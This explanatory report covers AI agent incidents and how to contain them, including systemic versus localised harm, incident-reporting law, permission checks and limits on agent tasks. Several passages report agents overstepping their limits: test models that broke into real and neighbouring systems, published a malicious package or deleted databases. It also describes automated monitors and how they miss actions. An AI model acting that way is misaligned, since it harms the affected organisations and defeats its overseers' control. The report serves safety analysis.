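Clear instructions prevent accidents by making a harmful reading of the task less likely. They do much less against a malicious user, who writes the instructions, or a hijacker, who replaces them. In the earlier dollar example, a precise task made destructive runs on the file server 100 times rarer. Suppose instead that a hijacker takes over one run in 1,000, however carefully the manager has worded the task, and does as much damage as the account allows. The expected loss per run is $1,000 if the account can access the whole server and $1 if it can access only one folder.

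Narrowing an agent's task can still help indirectly. If an agent's only job is to delete temporary files, a monitor can more easily spot it sending invoices to a stranger. An agent with a narrow job may also have no reason to read strangers' emails.

Attackers also aim for the worst outcome their access allows, while an accident often does less damage than it could. An agent that deletes a database by mistake will often leave the backups alone, even if its key would let it delete them too, but an attacker has good reason to target them. According to Anthropic, a lone French-speaking activist used Claude in attacks on European political parties and organisations connected to them in the spring of 2026. The activist tampered with one victim's backups so that restoring the site would have let the activist back in.

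In direct misuse, the victim cannot control the attacker's agent and can only limit the consequences of a break-in. In another of Anthropic's cases, criminals went from a single stolen developer token to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. A token limited to one project would have given them much less access.

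## Localised and systemic incidents

A criminal who steals a token for one project can harm one company, but if the token gives access to a service that thousands of companies use, the theft can harm all of them.

A localised incident is harm confined to one organisation, system or group, which others can contain and absorb. A systemic incident is harm that spreads across organisations, or strikes many at once through something they share. When the agent on the company server deleted seven years of invoices, the company could at least ask its customers and suppliers for their copies. If agents at those firms had deleted their copies on the same day, the company could not have recovered the invoices this way.

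### Extent is separate from severity

People often use "systemic" to mean "very bad", but a single death is grave and localised, while a brief failure of a shared service is systemic and mild:

| | Localised | Systemic |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | An agent deletes one office's old drafts | A login service that thousands of companies use fails for ten minutes |
| Grave | An agent at one hospital changes a dose and a patient dies | A payment network fails for a week |

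The two kinds of incident call for different responses. After the death, the hospital has to find out what went wrong and answer to the family. No single customer can fix the cause of the login failure, and each may waste time looking for a fault in its own systems until somebody tells them that the others have the same problem.

### Tests for classifying an incident

Counting the independent organisations affected is a sensible first step in telling systemic incidents from localised ones. Ten branches of a bank count as one organisation, because head office can switch off an agent in all of them. A high count isn't enough to make an incident systemic, since unrelated accidents can happen in the same week. The harm must also have a shared cause or have spread from one organisation to another.

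Others can absorb harm more easily when substitutes are available. If one hotel's booking system fails, travellers can book elsewhere, but they can't if every hotel in town uses the same system. Harm is also easier to absorb when it is reversible, because the loss is temporary. Time to detection matters most when harm can spread. Staff notice within minutes when their computers stop, but an agent that slightly alters customer records may go unnoticed for months while other companies copy the errors into their own files.

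These last considerations help predict whether an incident will spread, but they don't determine on their own whether it is localised or systemic. An irreversible loss that nobody notices for a year is still localised if it stays within one firm.

### Three ways an incident becomes systemic

Harm can spread through connected systems. Suppose an intruder, human or AI, finds working credentials for an average of R further organisations in each one it enters. If R is 0.5, a break-in reaches two organisations on average, including the first (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 and so on). For any R below 1, the average total is 1/(1 − R), so lowering R from 0.9 to 0.8 halves it from ten to five. Once R reaches 1, only the number of organisations left to enter limits the average. Removing a few spare credentials therefore prevents far more harm in a closely connected industry than in a loosely connected one.

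Many organisations can also depend on one component, such as a cloud provider or a security program. A fault in it then reaches all of them directly, without spreading from one to the next. The component's level of system access largely determines how much damage the fault can do at each organisation.

Finally, many copies of a model can make the same mistake. If a model tends to interpret "old files" as files created long ago, it may delete old invoices at 1,000 companies with unconnected networks. The deletions may happen at different times, because each one follows a user's request to delete old files, and they may look like separate accidents unless someone compares them. An update to the model could also change its behaviour everywhere on the same day, and an attacker who finds text that hijacks one copy can try it on the others.

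Nobody has measured how often copies of a model at different companies fail in the same way. OpenAI's agents behaved alike when they attacked Hugging Face, but they had read one another's messages, so it is unclear whether they did so because they were similar or because they imitated one another.

### One thousand firms

Imagine 1,000 firms, each with a 1% chance of a serious failure in any year. On average, ten fail per year, whether the causes are separate or shared. If the failures are independent, the yearly number stays close to ten. If a single cause brings down all the firms together, nothing happens in 99 years out of 100, and then everything fails at once:

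| | Independent failures | One shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| Expected failures per year | 10 | 10 |
| Chance of no failures in a year | About 1 in 23,000 | 99 in 100 |
| Chance of more than 20 failures | Less than 1 in 500 | 1 in 100 |
| Chance of at least 100 failures | About 1 in 10⁶⁴ | 1 in 100 |

Real firms have some risks of their own and share others, and even a small shared risk changes the result. If only a hundredth of each firm's risk comes from the shared cause, the chance of all 1,000 failing in the same year is 1 in 10,000, still far higher than the chance of 100 independent failures.

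The expected damage can differ even though the expected number of failures is the same. Suppose 20 repair crews serve the whole industry, and each can restore one firm per day. Ten failures scattered over a year cause about ten days of lost business. If all 1,000 firms fail together, the crews need 50 days to restore them, and the firms lose 25,500 days of business in total. Since this happens in one year out of 100, the average loss is 255 days per year, about 25 times as much as with independent failures.

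No firm can see this difference in its own records. Each firm correctly estimates its risk at 1%, and each may have good reasons for choosing the same supplier as all the others.

### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. AI did not cause the failure, but it shows how a fault in a shared component with broad system access can crash many computers.

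CrowdStrike's Falcon software monitors computers for signs of an attack. To monitor enough of the system, it runs partly in the kernel, the core of the operating system, where programs have almost unlimited privileges. A crash in the kernel stops the whole computer, whereas a user can usually carry on with something else when an ordinary program crashes.

CrowdStrike released the update at 04:09 UTC. It required Falcon to check 21 values, but Falcon supplied only 20, so the software tried to read a value that wasn't there and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike's checking program had passed the update because of a separate bug. The company withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers that had already received it crashed again whenever they restarted, and staff often had to go to each machine and delete the file by hand.

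Fewer than 1% of the world's Windows computers crashed, but they included machines at airlines, hospitals, banks and broadcasters. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days. The insurer Parametrix estimated that the 500 largest US companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion directly.

CrowdStrike found the fault quickly and could reverse it, but the damage was enormous. Many customers had no substitute because their spare computers also ran Falcon, and the repairs needed more staff than IT departments had. An AI agent with authority to release updates, or with administrator rights at many companies, could make the same kind of mistake.

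### The OECD's definitions

Governments have their own terms for AI incidents, and most sort them by severity. Wei and Heim (2025) write in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* that there was no agreed definition of an AI incident as of July 2025.

The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads directly or indirectly to harm. The definition covers four kinds of harm: injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of rights, and harm to property (including financial losses), communities or the environment. The paper classes near misses separately, as AI hazards.

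A serious AI incident involves a death or a serious form of one of these harms, though a disruption of infrastructure must also be irreversible. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community or society and may test or exceed its ability to cope using its own resources.

The OECD's scale ranks incidents by severity, and even a disaster may be localised under its definition. The definition's mention of coping comes close to the plain distinction between localised and systemic incidents, which also depends on whether others can absorb the harm. But a chemical leak that overwhelms one town is a disaster under that definition and still a localised incident if neighbouring towns can send help. The OECD's companion article, *Name it to tame it*, treats the scope, scale and reversibility of harm as dimensions to consider alongside severity, but the categories themselves make little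 use of them.

### European law

The EU's AI Act has a similar definition of a serious incident, and a single death is enough to meet it. The reporting deadlines depend more on an incident's extent. Under Article 73, providers of high-risk AI systems normally have up to 15 days to report a serious incident, or 10 if someone has died, but only two if it is a "widespread infringement" or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

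A widespread infringement is a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states. This is the closest the Act's incident rules come to defining a systemic incident, but it depends on the number of countries affected, not the number of organisations. A fault that stopped every firm in one country might therefore fall outside the definition, even though a single company's app could meet it. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025), the two-day deadline applies only if the infringement is also a serious incident.

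The draft guidance interprets "irreversible" narrowly. Its examples include contaminated water, a power substation that would take years to replace, and essential records that nobody can reconstruct. An outage that staff can repair within a week doesn't qualify as an infrastructure disruption, no matter how many organisations have to stop work.

Article 73 starts to apply in August 2026, but legislators have since postponed many of the rules on which it depends. The duties for one large group of high-risk systems now begin on 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Cuatrecasas notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* that the delay covers the part of the Act on high-risk systems. Article 73 is in a different part, but it probably has few systems to apply to until December 2027.

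The Act also uses the term "systemic risk", but defines it as a risk that is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale across the value chain (the businesses that build on one another's products). Systemic incidents also involve spread, but they don't require advanced capabilities. For example, an old model inside widely used payroll software could cause a systemic incident without posing a systemic risk in the legal sense.

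*The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) studied more than 200 cases from a public database of AI incidents and concluded that the risk of harm had so far correlated only weakly with a model's capabilities. The database relies on news reports, and the study predates the break-ins by AI agents in 2026, in which advanced hacking skills clearly mattered. *Recital 110*, an explanatory passage in the AI Act, states that a model's reach, autonomy and access to tools also affect systemic risk.

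The voluntary *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) turns these ideas into steps for developers. It lists features that contribute to systemic risk, such as wide reach, speed, chain reactions and harm that is hard to reverse, which overlap with several of the tests above. It also treats access to tools and critical infrastructure as a possible source of risk. The deadline for reporting an incident, however, depends on the type of harm: two days for an irreversible infrastructure disruption, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm.

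Developers may combine several similar serious incidents in one report, as act legal notes in *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Under the code, they should also report any related patterns they have noticed, including near misses. But only a serious incident triggers the reporting duty, so 1,000 small deletions might never lead to a report.

### California and New York

California's law on advanced AI models, the State of California's *California SB 53* (2025), requires developers to report "critical safety incidents". There are four kinds:

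- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, and this results in death or injury
- a "catastrophic risk" materialises and causes harm
- a developer or user loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to evade controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

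A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evading control, or acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or something that would be a serious crime if a person did it.

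The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* uses the same definitions. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident once they have good reason to believe it has occurred, compared with 15 days from discovery in California. Both states require developers to notify an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

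Neither law has a criterion for how many organisations an incident affected. Their damage threshold also applies to a "single incident", and it isn't obvious whether 1,000 companies that lose their invoices because of the same model over several months have suffered one incident or 1,000.

The examples from the plain distinction show how differently these terms work:

| Official term | One patient's death after an agent changes a dose | A ten-minute failure at thousands of companies |
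|---|---|---|
| OECD AI incident | Yes | Yes, if it causes financial loss or disrupts critical infrastructure |
| OECD serious AI incident | Yes | Probably not |
| OECD AI disaster | No | No |
| EU serious incident | Yes, if the system is one the Act covers | Probably not |
| California and New York critical safety incident | Only if it followed a loss of control or unauthorised access to the weights | No |

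A much larger failure could also fall outside the strictest definitions. Suppose an advanced model had written and released CrowdStrike's update by mistake. The damage would have passed California's $1 billion threshold, but the incident would not have qualified, because it would have involved no cyberattack or theft and the model would not have evaded anyone's control. Under the EU's draft guidance, the disruption would not have counted as irreversible, but the failure could still have been a serious incident if delayed treatment had badly harmed a patient. The OECD's broadest category would have included it.

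### Four hard cases

Real incidents involving AI or suspected AI are often harder to classify than a failed login service:

| Case | Organisations affected | Connection between them | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS database deletion | PocketOS and its customers | They used the same booking software | Systemic on a small scale |
| Claude's malicious package | The owners of 15 systems, with serious known harm at one | A public software registry | Mostly a near miss |
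| Hugging Face intrusion | OpenAI, Hugging Face and a customer of Modal | Internet access and exposed credentials | Systemic, but contained |
| Outages of November 2026 | At least five large organisations and their users | None found | Separate incidents, some of them systemic |

The PocketOS deletion hit only one company's database, but it was systemic by the plain definition because independent car rental firms relied on that database. It was far smaller than CrowdStrike's failure and largely reversible.

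The malicious package counts mostly as a near miss because it could have spread through the public registry to far more than 15 systems, but the only known serious harm was a break-in at one company.

The Hugging Face intrusion counts as systemic because it crossed from one organisation to another. It would have been far larger if the agents had tampered with models that other companies download, but there is no evidence that they did.

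The intrusion might not have been reportable in California. Neither company reported a death, an injury or a billion-dollar loss, so the only remaining category is for models that deceive their developer, and it excludes some tests. Under the EU's code of practice, a serious cybersecurity breach is reportable within five days.

The outages of 11 to 17 November 2026 looked connected but may not have been. Failures hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency, and a network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide grounding of US flights in 25 years. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (November 2026) that the government and the companies had found no evidence of a link or a cyberattack. Microsoft said that AI had not caused its outage.

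Chance alone can produce such a cluster. If large organisations averaged one newsworthy outage a week, and the outages were independent, there would be about a 17% chance that at least one calendar week in a given year had five or more. The true rate may be higher or lower, but five failures in a week are weak evidence of a common cause.

AI may have contributed indirectly. Organisations are rushing to fix software flaws that AI has found, and rushed fixes can cause failures. The US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to this kind of work. If the same pressure caused several of the other outages, they would share a cause, though a much less direct one than a faulty file on 8.5 million computers.

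It is unclear whether the whole cluster was one larger incident. Either way, the week also contained systemic incidents. The aviation fault stopped many airlines at once, and Microsoft 365 serves many organisations.

### Testing escalation rules on real incidents

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) develops eight criteria for deciding which AI incidents need international coordination and tests them on ten documented cases. The criteria cover whether AI was a cause, whether the incident shares a root cause with earlier ones, how severe the harm is, and whether that harm can cross borders or be undone. A few events, such as the theft of a model's weights, trigger an alarm before anyone is harmed.

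Five of the ten incidents met the criteria for escalation, including the Chinese espionage campaign that used Claude Code. Two more received a lower-level alert. One of these was at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, where researchers obtained about 1.5 million access tokens from an exposed database in under three minutes. The other three led to no international response, in one case because nobody had confirmed that AI was involved.

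The criteria worked best for sudden, severe events with a clear cause. They worked less well for the non-consensual sexualised images of people that users made with the Grok chatbot, at a peak of about 6,700 per hour. No single image scored as severe enough to escalate. The case qualified only because, under the criteria, incidents with the same root cause are grouped and assessed together.

Gomez and colleagues argue that the AI Act and SB 53 would tend to miss such cases because they assess incidents one at a time. EU rules already require banks and other financial firms to combine related computer incidents. Those rules also measure extent more directly than the AI laws do, using thresholds such as more than 100,000 affected clients, more than 24 hours of disruption or effects in at least two member states.

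They also criticise rules that apply only once harm is confirmed. Countries must report a single case of smallpox to the World Health Organization immediately, because by the time many people are ill it may be too late to contain the disease. Similarly, a stolen model may cause harm that its developer can't see.

The evidence for these criticisms is limited. The researchers chose the ten incidents, made the judgements themselves and tested their own criteria, so they did not measure how many incidents the laws miss. They are also inconsistent about severity, saying that grouping got the Grok images over the severity threshold but reporting elsewhere that the case didn't reach it in any category of harm. The gap they identify is still visible in the text of the laws, whatever severity score the images deserve.

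### Matters of degree and small incidents that add up

One objection to the distinction is that it has no natural boundary. PocketOS's customers, 15 systems and 8.5 million computers lie on a continuous scale, so any cutoff for calling an incident systemic, whether two organisations or ten, would be arbitrary.

This is true, but the degree can be measured. Let ρ (rho) be the correlation between failures at any two firms, from 0 if they are independent to 1 if they always fail together. For n firms that each have a yearly chance p of failing, the standard deviation, which is the typical distance from the average number of failures, is:

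√(np(1 − p)(1 + (n − 1)ρ))

For the 1,000 firms, the yearly variation is about 3 when ρ is 0, above 10 when ρ is only 0.01, and nearly 100 when ρ is 1. A dependence too weak to notice between any two firms can therefore more than triple the variation across all of them. Insurers and regulators can act on an estimate of ρ without setting a threshold for what counts as "systemic".

Many small incidents can add up to a large harm, and Perset and Aranda allow for this by including a "series of events" in their definitions. Whether the total is systemic depends on what the incidents have in common. If one model misreads the same kind of request at 1,000 offices, the losses share a cause, so they form a systemic incident even if nobody has noticed it. Road accidents kill more than a million people a year worldwide, but these deaths are not a systemic incident because the crashes are mostly unrelated.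 One crash rarely leads to another in the next town, and no single repair would prevent them all.

Unrelated incidents can become systemic if they exhaust a shared resource. For example, a thousand small frauds by different criminals using different AI tools might overwhelm fraud investigators, which would make even ordinary frauds harder to contain.

Some harms never appear as incidents. Hoffmann gives the examples of companion chatbots that damage people's relationships and students who rely too much on AI. Gomez and colleagues call similar harms standing conditions, because they have no clear beginning or end. Since an alarm for every such harm would sound constantly, they propose that regulators set a normal range for the rate of harm and investigate when the rate leaves it, as banks do with fraud losses.

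If an alarm were set to go off when more than 20 of the 1,000 firms' systems failed in a year, chance alone would trigger it less than once in 500 years, but a shared failure would trigger it immediately. The alarm would work only if the firms reported to the same place. Wei and Heim found that safety systems in other industries often draw on many kinds of reporter. In US aviation, one main system supplies most reports of collisions with wildlife, but at least ten other systems contribute, and together they capture an estimated 91% of collisions.

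AI developers are well placed to notice when copies of a model fail in the same way, because they can compare activity across customers. But Gomez and colleagues point out that developers also have the least incentive to report what they find. With open-weight models, the developer may never see the failures.

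## Ways of limiting the task

A company can't stop other firms' copies of a model from repeating a mistake, but it can leave fewer decisions to its own copy. The office manager could turn "clean up old files" into a bounded task one sentence at a time:

| What the manager writes | What this settles |
|---|---|
| "Clean up old files." | Almost nothing |
| "Delete files in the Temp folder that nobody has opened since January 2025." (replaces the original request) | What counts as old, where to look and what to do |
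| "Do not open, change or delete anything outside that folder, and do not use any login you come across." | Where the job ends |
| "If you cannot free 200 gigabytes this way, stop and tell me how much you freed. That is an acceptable result." | What to do if the job is impossible |
| "Before deleting anything, send me a list of the files and their owners, and wait for my approval." | Who makes the irreversible decision |
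| "Stop after one hour or 5,000 deletions." | How far a mistake can go |

### Stating the scope

An explicit scope lists the targets, the permitted actions and the boundaries. For example, a manager can name the one folder the agent may access, because a list of forbidden folders would probably leave some out.

Avoiding phrases like "clean up" also helps. *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026) examined harmless requests that had led agents to do damage. It attributed 35.6% of the cases it classified to wording that put a tidy result first, such as "clean up" or "don't leave extras". Agents given such requests deleted or overwrote the original files.

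Even a temporary folder can contain files that people want to keep. Under the criteria in *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), a user may well want an agent to delete a program's temporary files, but deleting unrelated files from the same folder counts as unintended excess. The manager's cutoff date protects unrelated files that are recent, but not a contract that somebody saved there in 2023.

Clear wording reduces unauthorised changes but doesn't eliminate them. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 leading models on 201 office tasks. Agents made changes the user had not authorised in 15.2% of runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that achieved the goal, so checking only whether the goal was achieved would miss most of them. Unauthorised changes were most common when the request was ambiguous, but they still occurred in an average of 8.4% of runs on unambiguous tasks that contained some other trap.

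A written scope also helps any software that reviews the agent's actions. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) evaluates the automatic checks in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code on 128 tasks, including clearing out files and old branches (parallel versions of a project's code). The checks improved when they had an explicit statement of what the user had authorised.

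In August 2026, Anthropic advised its outside testers to phrase boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims, such as "You do not have internet access". A claim can turn out to be false, and an agent told it is offline that then finds a connection has to explain the contradiction. In two of the four break-ins, Claude Mythos 5 and the internal research model concluded that the internet was simulated. An instruction applies whether or not the connection exists. In an office, "you can't open the finance folder" is likewise false if the agent is using an administrator's account.

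This advice is based on what went wrong in the incidents, not on an experiment comparing the two wordings. The closest evidence is the rerun in which an operator's note prohibiting access stopped Claude Opus 4.7 completely.

An agent can become less likely to follow instructions as it works. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5 became less likely to heed a reminder of its scope over three turns. Most of the decline came after the first turn, when the share of reruns in which the model stopped fell from 90% to 55%. An agent that hasn't started misbehaving may heed its limits for longer, but a developer would be unwise to rely on stating them once at the start of a ten-hour job.

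### A way to stop

If the Temp folder holds only 50 gigabytes, the manager's agent can't free 200 without breaking a rule. The manager can check the folder's size in a few seconds. Anthropic similarly asks testers to confirm that a challenge is solvable in principle before they run it, because agents often look for other routes when a target is offline.

Nobody can check everything in advance, so the agent also needs permission to give up on a task it can't complete. Anthropic gave the internal research model a command for ending a broken exercise and reran the exercise from different points. The model gave up in every rerun that began within four turns of finding its target gone, but in only 40% of those that began later.

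The result comes from one model and one replayed transcript. The new instructions also combined the command with a demand for reasons and a promise of no penalty, so it's unclear which of the three mattered. The difference between the two starting points does suggest that an agent should be told it can give up before it gets stuck. The command also has to end the task. The early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to give up eight times, but its exercise kept running.

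An agent that can easily give up on a task might do so whenever the work gets difficult. Anthropic left exercises that reward a model for accepting failure out of the released Mythos 5's training, partly because weak evidence suggested they made models lazy. The company no longer thinks the exercises were particularly responsible for laziness. In a later comparison, a version of the model trained on a wider set of these exercises had a median score of 2 for biased reasoning on a ten-point scale, against 4 for the released model (lower is better).

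### Clarifying questions

The rewritten request still has gaps. A virus scanner opens every file on the server each night, so on a literal reading there may be no file that "nobody has opened" since January 2025. The agent could ask the manager what to do.

Models differ in how they handle such gaps. *LHAW* (2026) removed details from long tasks and gave agents a simulated user to question. Another language model judged the questions. Among trials in which the agent asked anything, GPT-5.2 asked for more clarification than it needed in 38%, while Google's Gemini models asked for too little in 31%. Across all models, agents asked for too little in 26% of these trials, and in 48% of those where they went on to fail the task. Poor questions may have caused some of those failures, but a confusing task could also lead to both poor questions and failure.

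Telling a model to ask more questions is a crude remedy. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that with prompting alone, models either asked about every query or asked vague questions that didn't recover the missing information. They propose training with two rewards. One is for asking when a query is ambiguous and answering when it isn't. The other is for asking questions whose replies raise the probability of the correct answer, and it grows with the size of that increase.

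*Asking What Matters* (2026), which deals with programming tasks, warns that extra questions can waste the user's effort and fill the prompt with irrelevant material, cancelling out the benefit of whatever the agent learns. Developers also have a commercial reason to discourage extra questions. Anthropic discouraged them by penalising unnecessary questions when training Mythos 5.

The more basic limitation is that an agent asks for clarification only if it notices that its instructions are unclear. An agent that is confident "old" means "created long ago" won't ask what the user meant by it.

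### Approval before irreversible actions

Requiring approval for deletions works even when the agent is confident. The approval has to come before the deletion, because agents are poor at recognising damage afterwards. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses users' reports of agents damaging their files. In 68% of the reports that described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong.

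The weak point of permission prompts is the person approving them. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of prompts. Most of those commands are probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness. The company therefore had a research vendor pay 1,053 testers to work on coding tasks, and during each session the text of one prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

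An automated check, in which a second model reviews each action, blocked 89% of the same commands. People caught only six that it missed, so requiring both approvals would have raised the total only from 937 to 943 out of 1,053, or 89.6%. Anthropic designed the comparison and sells the product. The testers also had none of their own work at stake, and a developer whose own database was at risk might read more carefully.

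The automated check performs worse on the cases closest to the manager's. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an earlier test on 52 real actions in which an agent had tried to help but gone beyond what the user authorised. The check missed 17% of them, and it wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions.

The check is meant to block incidents like one in which a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked out those that matched a pattern and issued a command to delete them, although the user may have meant only the copies on one computer. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly classed the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as approved by the user, so a vague request can cause errors in the check as well as in the agent.

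People without technical training have a harder job still. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant for a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions or permanently deleting an old timesheet. Yan compared three arrangements:

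| Arrangement | Share of the excess actions shown to people that they approved | Share of all excess actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person decides on every action | 40% | 60% |
| An automated check refers doubtful actions to the person | 46% | 54% |
| The person sets rules in advance (allow, ask or never) | 67% | 40% |

The automated check correctly referred all seven excess actions to people, who then approved nearly half of them. Advance rules did worst because participants chose "ask" for 81% of them, which only postponed the decision. Some approvals may have been sincere. For example, almost everyone let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had requested but many people would welcome. The timesheet deletion is harder to explain that way, yet 59% of those whose rules led to a prompt about it approved it.

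Fewer and more readable approval requests might help. Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual prompts. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) describes products that ask users to approve a whole plan, and notes that the usual alternative, showing the raw text of a command, typically doesn't help people without technical skills. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, suggests that prompts should also show whether an action can be undone. The manager's list of files and owners likewise requires one decision, and an invoice belonging to the finance department would stand out.

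Refusing a request takes as much care as approving one, because agents are built to look for another route when a request is denied. Some practitioners experienced this as overreach because they had objected to the purpose of the action, not just to the particular permission. Answering "no, keep these files" is safer than clicking "deny" on one delete command.

### Limits on time, steps and spending

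Claude Code's automated check also counts the actions it refuses. After three refusals in a row or 20 in a session, it halts the agent and leaves the decision to the user. A simpler limit ends the run after a fixed time or number of actions, whatever the agent is doing. If the harness tracks the time or actions, the agent can't get around the limit by arguing for an exception.

The timelines that Anthropic published for three of its break-ins give an idea of what a limit of 1,000 actions would have achieved:

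| Model | When the serious harm began | Would the limit have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Found and attacked the real company from action 1,816 | Yes |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published its malicious package after action 1,395 | Yes |
| Internal research model | Began breaking into neighbouring systems at action 772 | No |

A limit of 700 would have prevented all three, but it would also have ended legitimate attempts at hard challenges. Even in short tasks, a limit can sharply reduce an agent's success rate. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) had an agent attempt 300 software problems under different limits. It solved 12% of them with one to four rounds of tool use and 29% with nine to twelve, even though they had told it to plant a security flaw in about half of the longer attempts.

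Time limits don't prevent fast mistakes. The agent at PocketOS deleted the company's database in nine seconds. For such harms, it makes more sense to directly limit what is at risk, such as the number of files deleted, messages sent or dollars spent. A $50 spending limit would have stopped the assistant that bought a plane ticket to Japan when its user wanted cheesecake ingredients.

Any hard stop can also interrupt a job halfway. If an agent is stopped after moving half of a project's files to an archive, the project may be unusable, so the manager's limit is better suited to deletions that don't depend on one another.

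### Penalties for side effects

All these methods require someone to anticipate what might go wrong. Reinforcement learning researchers have looked for a general penalty that would discourage side effects nobody has listed. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) proposed attainable utility preservation, which penalises an agent for changing its ability to achieve other goals. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves the vase, so the agent has a reason to avoid breaking it even if no designer mentioned vases.

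In the form used a year later by Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, the agent's reward for an action becomes:

R(s,a) − (λ/N) Σ|Qᵢ(s,a) − Qᵢ(s,no-op)|

- s is the current state of the world, a is the action, and no-op means doing nothing.
- R(s,a) is the ordinary reward for the task.
- N is the number of other goals, called auxiliary goals, and the sum Σ runs over all of them, from i = 1 to N.
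- Qᵢ(s,a) is the most reward the agent could expect to collect for auxiliary goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible, with later rewards counting slightly less.
- λ (lambda) is zero or more and sets the weight of the penalty.

Suppose the file server's agent earns one point for every 20 gigabytes it frees and has two auxiliary goals, preparing the tax return and answering customers' questions. If it does nothing, it could earn 10 points for the tax return and 6 for the questions. With λ set to 1, its two possible actions compare as follows:

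| Action | R | Q₁ (tax return) | Q₂ (questions) | Penalty | R minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete temporary files | 6 | 10 | 5 | ½ × (0 + 1) = 0.5 | 5.5 |
| Delete all old files | 10 | 0 | 2 | ½ × (10 + 4) = 7 | 3 |

With the penalty, the agent deletes only the temporary files instead of everything old. But if λ is below about 0.62, it still deletes the invoices, and if λ is above 12, its best option is to do nothing.

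The formula penalises gains in ability as well as losses. Otherwise, an agent could prevent its own shutdown without penalty, since staying switched on helps with almost any goal. Because gains count, the formula would also penalise an agent for obtaining an administrator's password, even before the agent had damaged anything.

The auxiliary goals in this example are conveniently relevant, but Turner and colleagues generated theirs at random. In their small grid worlds, five random goals were enough to prevent side effects. The simple version of the method failed a test in which the agent could disable its own off-switch. Because the agent could have waited one step and still disabled it, the penalty for doing so was 1 when it should have been 250. Looking several steps ahead solved the problem but required an accurate model of the world.

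The 2020 experiments used SafeLife, a much more complicated game in which patterns of cells grow and die. In the standard setting, an agent with a single auxiliary goal earned 98% of the usual reward and caused just over half the usual side effects. In another task, side effects fell by only a quarter. When the researchers raised λ far enough, the agent stopped moving.

Little of this has carried over directly to language-model agents. The SafeLife agent learned its Q-values by playing for a million steps, but a company can't let an agent learn the value of its invoices by repeatedly deleting them. Overman and Bayati kept the comparison with a cautious default but replaced the Q-values with scores from ten weaker models, which reviewed each proposed code change. When they allowed security flaws in 5% of accepted changes, the actual rate was 5.0%, down from 55% without the penalty. The agent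 then solved 14.3% of the problems, barely more than the 12% it solved by always making the minimal change. The method also needs feedback on whether each accepted change did harm, and because it controls an average rate, it is a poor defence against rare disasters.

### Narrow systems in place of general agents

The manager may not need an agent. A script that deletes files from the Temp folder once they reach a certain age can't decide to do anything else.

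K. Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, made a much larger version of this argument in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019). Drexler argued that people want services, such as translating a document or designing a part, and that each service can have a bounded goal, a fixed budget and an end point. A translation system needs wide knowledge of the world to work well, but its only task is to translate. On this view, even very advanced AI could consist of many specialised services, including some that develop new services, with no single agent pursuing broad goals over a long period.

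In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not Be Developed* (2025), Margaret Mitchell and three colleagues at Hugging Face rank systems by how much control people hand over, from a model whose output has no effect on what the program does next to one that writes and runs new code without predefined limits. They argue that the risks to people rise at each level and that developers should not build systems at the highest level. One of their examples is a false alarm in 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America and people caught the error by cross-checking. They accept agents with less autonomy, provided that people keep meaningful control.

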